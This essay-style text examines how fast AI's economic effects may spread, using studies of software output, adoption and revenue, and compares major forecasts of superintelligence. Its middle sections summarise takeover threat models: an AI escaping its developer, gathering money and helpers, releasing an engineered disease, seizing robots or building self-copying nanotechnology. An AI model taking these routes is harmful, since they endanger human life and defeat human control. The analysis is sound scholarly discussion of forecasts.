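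In both accounts, firms waited until adoption was profitable, but the accounts imply different forecasts for AI. If rebuilding and reorganising caused most of the delay, AI may spread slowly too. If the main problem was that most places had no cheap power, AI should spread much faster, because a firm in Nebraska can usually buy the same model at the same price and on the same day as a firm in San Francisco. Fiszbein and colleagues measure differences between industries, so their result can't show how much of the boom of the 1920s could have come earlier. It is still a good reason not to apply electricity's forty-year delay to AI without asking when AI will be profitable for each kind of work.

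### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. As the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, points out, they never claimed that AI was unimportant. They argue that its effects depend on several stages with different speeds. Narayanan illustrates them in his slides for a talk on the essay:

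1. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models.
2. Companies build it into a product, such as a code editor with AI.
3. Early adopters start using the product, for example to make simple apps for themselves.
4. People and organisations adapt to it, perhaps until everybody expects software tailored to them.

A breakthrough at the first stage can stall at any later one. One of the essay's examples is a program from the medical records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of the signs it relied on was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was of little help in catching infections that doctors hadn't noticed.

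Access to a product doesn't guarantee use either. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users had been using its reasoning models on a given day. After the company released GPT-5, which chose a suitable model for them, the figure rose to 7% within days. Most free users had gone months without adopting a major advance, but a change to the product quickly removed much of the delay.

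Critics of the essay accept that the stages exist but doubt that they will keep AI's effects gradual. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, allows that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that it doesn't follow that AI will repeat the pattern of earlier technologies. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander objected that many professionals, including doctors, were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. AI can also help with the later stages, for example by writing a product's code, whereas a dynamo could not redesign the factory around it. An intelligence explosion might need only one adopter, since an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends.

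In their September 2025 companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them supporters, because a single product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, the much better models of 2026 don't refute their thesis, since it is mostly about what happens after a model exists.

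Two months later, a joint article set out where they agreed with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of artificial general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. This concession makes the thesis much easier to accept, but it also makes slow adoption of today's AI limited evidence about the stronger systems that worry the other side.

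Narayanan and Kapoor made some specific predictions, including that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI's success against professional charity canvassers is some evidence against this prediction, although giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests.

### Cheap code and finished software

Software is a good test of the argument about stages, because AI early on made code easier to write and programmers' tools record every later step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier.

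| What they counted | Level after adopting AI tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which makes AI and human effort strong complements. If writing code initially made up half the cost of a release, unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 26% at that elasticity, according to the formula that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

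The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, though even a generous correction would leave most of it. According to Brian Eastwood's summary for MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because these agents can't release software directly. Excluding these agents, commits rose by 140%. A count of releases also treats a large new version the same as a small one.

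Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people were using more new software. The number of new apps had grown in four app marketplaces since mid-2025, though hardly at all in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data also exclude programs that firms write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

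*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a single software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests merged into the company's code. Staff had AI coding tools with no spending limit. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

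AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Other methods gave smaller gains, and developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The gain was only about 12% at first and grew as people used the tools more. Splitting work into smaller pieces can't explain the gain, because the typical pull request got bigger.

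Adopting AI also raised output much more in newer code, by 44% in repositories that the company had created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones. The 12% gain could be due to chance. Old code may resemble the old steam factories, which gained little from an electric motor until they were rebuilt. But the newer code also uses more modern technology, which may explain the difference instead.

He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case. If they are right, activity can double within a year under favourable conditions, but an average firm should expect less. Nobody knows how much the extra code was worth.

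### Adoption, profits and revenue

Surveys across the economy show rising use of AI but little sign that it is affecting profits at more firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. This is a reason not to assume that adoption brings profit, but the measure is crude. A firm whose gain from AI grew from 1% of earnings to 10% counts the same in both years, and the measure can miss savings that competition forces firms to pass on to customers.

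The share of US businesses that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If it kept rising at that rate, half of American businesses would use AI in less than five years. That would be much faster than the spread of electric motors, which took two decades to go from 5% to 50% of factory power. However, a business can say it uses AI after using a chatbot for one task.

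Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers took three years to reach about 20%. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, a number nobody outside the company has audited. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a free chatbot takes much less commitment than buying a computer. They note that the use Bick and his colleagues measured took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

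Adoption has gone further among programmers. *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that the first agentic coding assistant appeared in 2024 and that nearly all the major AI providers had a coding agent by spring 2025, after which adoption "ballooned". At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests written by AI rose from almost zero to about 90% within 28 months.

Revenue is stronger evidence than user counts, because customers can stop paying. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer. Google's audited annual revenue took three years to grow from $6 billion to $22 billion. In September 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters had reported in August, citing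 one source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are unaudited, and the most recent ones could be wrong by a lot, but growth would still be exceptionally fast if they were half as large.

AI companies' revenue can grow quickly while their customers' profits stay flat, because that revenue is a cost to the customers. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. An employer may be happy to pay $856 to make an expensive engineer more productive, but the payment is only evidence that the employer expects a benefit, which may arrive later or not at all.

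### Delays that AI can and can't remove

Some of the delays in these records come from tasks that AI may learn to do. Code review is the clearest case. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Pull requests by AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval.

The company responded by changing its review process. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%.

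It is hard to tell how much of this came from faster checking and how much from less checking. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they couldn't observe security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for a project got approval faster than its core members. A bottleneck can therefore disappear because people stop doing the work, and a forecaster who measures only speed will miss any resulting loss of quality.

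Better AI could remove other obstacles in the same way. It might rewrite old code, where today's tools help least, or test an app thoroughly before release. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can resolve bottlenecks as long as technical or institutional knowledge doesn't define the process. Limits on the customer's side are harder to remove, because people have only so many hours a day for apps, however many new ones developers publish.

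Other delays exist because regulators or laws can block an action. A software company can let AI approve changes to its own website, but an aircraft manufacturer can't do the same for flight controls, because regulators require independent checks of software whose failure could cause a crash. Even if an AI system did the checking perfectly, the manufacturer would still need the regulator to accept it. The law that kept Project Vend's agents from locking in the price of onions would also apply to a more intelligent agent, and a drug company can't skip legally required trials just because its model predicts with high confidence that a drug will work.

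Such rules can change quickly when governments want them to, as they did for Groves. More often, each hospital, regulator and landowner has to agree separately. AI can prepare the application in an afternoon and may make a better case for it, but how long the decision takes still depends on the people making it.

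## How forecasts of AI impact handle physical and institutional limits

The best-known forecasts of AI's impact all allow for delays from experiments, machinery and slow decisions, but they differ on how long those delays will be. Four of them cover most of the range of predicted delays.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that a superintelligence would kill everyone. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes how AI could fit up to a century of medical progress into a decade.

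The slowest forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median panelist gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, expects it in 2047.

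### What the four forecasts assume

The table shows whether each forecast accepts the weak form of each claim, accepts the strong form, or rejects the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares's remarks on speed and testing come from *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a supplement on their book's website. The words about hired humans come from an unsigned summary, Books That Slay's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis*. The words about a contest come from the book description at the bookseller Schweitzer Online.

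| Forecast | Substrate | Body | Resource | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Strong: thinking "at least 10,000 times faster than humans" | Weak: an AI "could pay humans" | Strong: testing "probably would not be much hindrance" | Strong: "The contest wouldn't even be close" |
| *AI 2027* | Strong: "much better than the best human at every cognitive task" | Weak: the AI needs robot factories | Weak: "heavily bottlenecked on compute to run experiments" | Weak: military adoption is "slow due to the bureaucracy" |
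| Amodei | Strong: "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" | Weak: it "can control existing physical tools" | Weak: without data, "more intelligence does not help" | Weak: social structures are "hard to change" |
| Expert panel | Weak: 80% chance of AGI before 2100 | No position | No position | No position |

None of the four rejects any of the claims. The first three accept that chips can do the thinking, so their disagreement can't come from the substrate claim. The strong mark for Yudkowsky and Soares on resources is a judgment call, because they accept that a superintelligence would need some time for experiments.

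The panel has no position on the last three claims because a median date doesn't reveal the panelists' reasons. One might expect slow research and another a shortage of chips. The definition of AGI also covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, in which the system must outperform 90% of professionals, so someone could expect AGI in 2050 and robots that can do plumbing in 2090. A forecaster who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%, which is half of 80%, and would reach even odds only after 2050.

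### From intelligence to physical power

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares have to explain how a program on a server could overpower eight billion people. According to Books That Slay, they answer that computers already affect the world through money, networks, people and robots. In the book's main story, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease that makes people depend on AI for treatment.

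The story ends with technology close to physical limits. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call the specific inventions speculative. These include artificial versions of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. They think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to physical limits than which machines it would build.

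A forecast of AI's impact depends on how long new technologies would take to develop. A machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person can do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes. Suppose a new technology takes 20 rounds of work, each with a year of human thought followed by two weeks of tests that nobody can shorten. People would need almost 21 years and the machine about nine months, making the machine 27 times as fast. If the tests in each round take six months instead, people would need 30 years and the machine ten, making it only three times as fast.

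Nine months would hardly hinder a superintelligence that nobody was trying to stop, but ten years would give people much more time to notice and respond. A superintelligence could probably use fewer rounds of testing, or run several tests at once, but Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence is justified only if it can avoid most of the slow rounds.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, claimed in 2025 that arguments for AI catastrophe assume intelligence yields unlimited physical power. That misdescribes Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect physical tests and accept the laws of physics. A catastrophe would also require only more power than people can resist. But Mueller has a point about their confidence. Lawfare's review of their book leaves open whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

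In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei gives a good reply to objections like Mueller's. He considers AI's lack of a body the best possible argument against the idea that it could take over the world, but answers that AI could seize existing robots, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the development of new ones. He also doubts that a takeover requires a physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

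This reply is more convincing about how an AI could take power than about how it could do without people afterwards. A president who gives orders by telephone still depends on soldiers, farmers and power station engineers. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity unless machines could already run the grid, make spare parts and mine the materials for them. An AI that wanted to survive would therefore need to have a large robot economy before it killed everyone, or some technology that could replace human industry much faster.

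### The nanotechnology dispute

Yudkowsky's best-known candidate for such a technology is nanotechnology. In a scenario he published in 2022, a superintelligence emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then gets somebody to mix the proteins, which form a tiny factory. The factory builds "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines with a diamond-like structure that copy themselves using sunlight and air.

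titotal, who calculated what a falling apple can reveal, examined this scenario in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. The idea goes back to Eric Drexler's 1991 thesis, which proposed nanoscale belts, gears and manipulators that would assemble materials molecule by molecule. titotal calls the thesis impressive for its time and considers some attacks on it unfair, but reports that most scientists are extremely sceptical of Drexler's designs.

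One difficulty is that the balance of forces changes as machines get smaller. If engineers shrink a part a millionfold in every direction, its volume falls by a factor of 10^18 but its surface area by only 10^12, so the forces that make surfaces stick together become roughly a million times stronger relative to its weight. Designers can't simply rely on simulation to solve such problems. With one of the most accurate standard methods in quantum chemistry, a molecule twice as large takes about 128 times as long to simulate. A superintelligence might find a better method, but it would still have to check the results against real molecules.

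Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that life already does something similar. Some bacteria copy themselves every 20 minutes in good conditions, so self-copying molecular machines are clearly possible. Bacteria also contain no diamond, so objections to diamondoid construction don't apply to them. But bacteria are poor evidence of how quickly anyone could invent a new kind of molecular machine, because evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of trials to produce them.

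titotal's critique therefore makes one route to catastrophe much less plausible without ruling out others. The engineered disease in the book, for instance, requires far less new technology than diamondoid bacteria. It would not solve the AI's problem of running an economy without people, though.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within "a year or two". Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research, which is one half of her argument. titotal's objections apply to the other half, the step from very capable AI to working nanotechnology.

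### Returns to intelligence in biology

Amodei's 2024 essay covers that step more carefully. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system that works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doesn't expect it to transform the world within days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". But he also rejects the opposite view, that missing data and slow institutions would keep it from contributing much.

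A highly intelligent AI system would still run short of other things, just as an air force can have more pilots than planes. Amodei lists five limits on the "marginal returns to intelligence": the speed of the outside world, missing data, complexity and chaos, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around most of these over time, for example by developing a cell test to replace an animal experiment.

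For biology, he predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in the first five to ten years after such a system exists. The argument has three steps:

1. Roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR, arguably drives more than half of the progress in biology.
2. The same few people often make these discoveries, often on small projects and years later than they could have. This suggests that talent limits progress more than money or lengthy experiments do.
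3. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI systems could pursue them all at once and make them at least ten times as often.

The second step is the weakest. Amodei's example is the 25 years between the discovery of CRISPR and its use for gene editing. But researchers worked out only in 2005 that some of the DNA between the CRISPR repeats came from viruses, and they did so by searching databases much larger than those of the 1980s. A genius in 1990 would have lacked much of the evidence. We can also easily overestimate how obvious a discovery was once we know which clues mattered.

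Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which is at least as fast on average. The two views are compatible, because running more projects at once increases total progress without making any single project faster.

The prediction depends on how long clinical trials take. Amodei thinks a drug that works really well could get through the whole process in about a year, and notes that COVID vaccines were approved in nine months. At that rate, researchers could complete ten rounds in ten years, using the results of each to plan the next. If a round took five years, they could complete only two. The COVID trials were an unusually favourable case because so many people caught the disease that there were soon enough infections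 to compare. Rentosertib's phase III trial has to follow each patient for a year. Amodei accepts that effects on ageing take even longer to measure, and that people might double the human lifespan within the forecast period without knowing it yet.

In his 2026 essay, Amodei stresses speed more than limits. He writes that AI is already substantially accelerating Anthropic's work and may be one to two years from building its successor on its own. He accepts that some companies will take years to adopt AI, but says this will "merely buy us time", because startups can replace companies that adapt too slowly. The main limit he does stress is chips and the tools for making them, which he calls the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. He wants the United States to use this bottleneck by refusing to sell either to China's government.

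He also recalls the 2024 essay as suggesting that annual economic growth of 10–20% may be possible. The essay was more cautious. It described 20% growth as a dream scenario for developing countries, and he warned that this would not happen by default.

### Changing one assumption in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a shortage of compute limits how much AI speeds up research. In September 2027, an American company runs 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at AI research than any human. Each copy thinks about 50 times as fast as a person, so together they do as much work as 15 million copies running at human speed. Yet algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as they would without AI, because the company doesn't have enough compute for experiments. A Chinese rival with half as much compute progresses at half the pace. Because the forecast accounts for this limit, Dettmers's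 complaint that people treat intelligence as purely abstract doesn't fit it.

A 50-fold gain is still a demanding assumption. If training runs and other steps that AI can't speed up took 2% of the original research time, progress could be at most 50 times as fast. If they took 10%, it could be at most ten times as fast. In the story, getting from an AI that matches the best human researchers to superintelligence takes four months, from August to December 2027. At 50 times the normal speed, that is almost 17 years of ordinary research. At ten times, the same research would take 20 months, and superintelligence would arrive in April 2029.

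The next step in the forecast is from superintelligence to a changed economy. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecast's lead author, could imagine most people's lives staying much the same while robot factories filled nearby "special economic zones". Robots would do the physical work there, and special rules would make permits easier to get.

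Suppose the zones start with a million robots and need a billion, which takes about ten doublings. If the number doubles every three months, they reach a billion in two and a half years. The table shows what happens when one limit changes.

| What changes | Superintelligence | One billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | December 2027 | June 2030 |
| Research is at most ten times as fast | April 2029 | October 2031 |
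| Robots double only once a year | December 2027 | December 2037 |
| Permits add three months to each doubling | December 2027 | December 2032 |

In this example, slowing research fivefold delays the billion robots by 16 months, but slowing robot production fourfold delays them by seven and a half years. A forecaster could therefore be right about when superintelligence arrives but wrong by most of a decade about the robot economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues already allow for the delay in research, because they think AI could plausibly improve up to five times more slowly in 2027 than in their story.

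Robots may also be less important than the story suggests. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on LessWrong by someone who expects AGI almost as soon, points out that the world already has billions of "human-shaped things" that can follow instructions. A superintelligence could hire some of them for early construction. But most people already have jobs, so hiring hundreds of millions of them would take them away from other work.

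### Views of technological history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mostly disagreements about the history of technology, even when they look technical. They identify three questions behind these disputes: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will keep overcoming bottlenecks. They place the heavier burden of proof on those who expect a transformation, whom they call "transformationalists", because that position needs favourable answers to all three.

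Fisher and Severini give the example of a long dispute between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil thinks that technology as a whole grows exponentially, because a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. Modis thinks that growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. On a standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the distance left to the ceiling. At 10% of the ceiling, that rate has fallen by only a tenth, so early data can hardly distinguish the two views. Knowing that growth follows an S-curve also isn't enough to locate the ceiling. In 2005, Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92%.

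Fisher and Severini's finding applies better to that dispute than to the newer forecasts. Amodei's expectation of powerful AI within a few years requires only that recent trends continue for that long, not that growth follow an exponential law. Researchers can also measure some of the relevant factors, such as how much compute AI companies use for experiments. Someone who predicts that bottlenecks will keep AI's effects small for 20 years also needs evidence about those bottlenecks.

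But Fisher and Severini are right about the parts of a forecast that nobody can measure yet. A forecaster who expects robot factories to spread the way electricity did will predict decades, while one who compares them to the Manhattan Project may predict three years. No existing data show which comparison is better. Beliefs about the future can also change the resources available. As Fisher and Severini point out, companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to race towards it.

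### How the forecasts have done so far

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has compared the scenario with events. It first estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, an AI that can replace the best programmers arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 75% of the pace, it would arrive around November 2027, and at 65%, around March 2028. Superintelligence would arrive in late 2028 or spring 2029 instead of December 2027. These dates assume that every stage slows equally, but early delays could slow the later stages more, because those stages depend on AI's help with research.

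This is a good result for such a specific forecast, especially as 2027 was only the forecasters' most likely year for AGI and their median dates were later.

Expert panels have made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, the median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

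These errors were all mainly about capability. There is much less evidence on impact, though *AI 2027* seems to have done reasonably well on revenue. In its scenario, the leading company has $35 billion in revenue in 2026. By September 2026, OpenAI's reported annualised revenue was twice that, so its total for the year could easily match the scenario's figure. But revenue can rise long before factories or hospitals work differently.

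The more dramatic predictions about impact are still untested. Nobody has built a robot economy run by a superintelligence, and Amodei's forecast period of five to ten years begins only once his "country of geniuses" exists. The panels' mistakes are a good reason to expect AI to pass tests sooner than the median expert predicts, but a much weaker reason to expect robots or new medicines equally early. Similarly, a forecaster who correctly predicted how much code AI would write, and expected releases of finished programs to rise in step, would have badly overestimated those releases.
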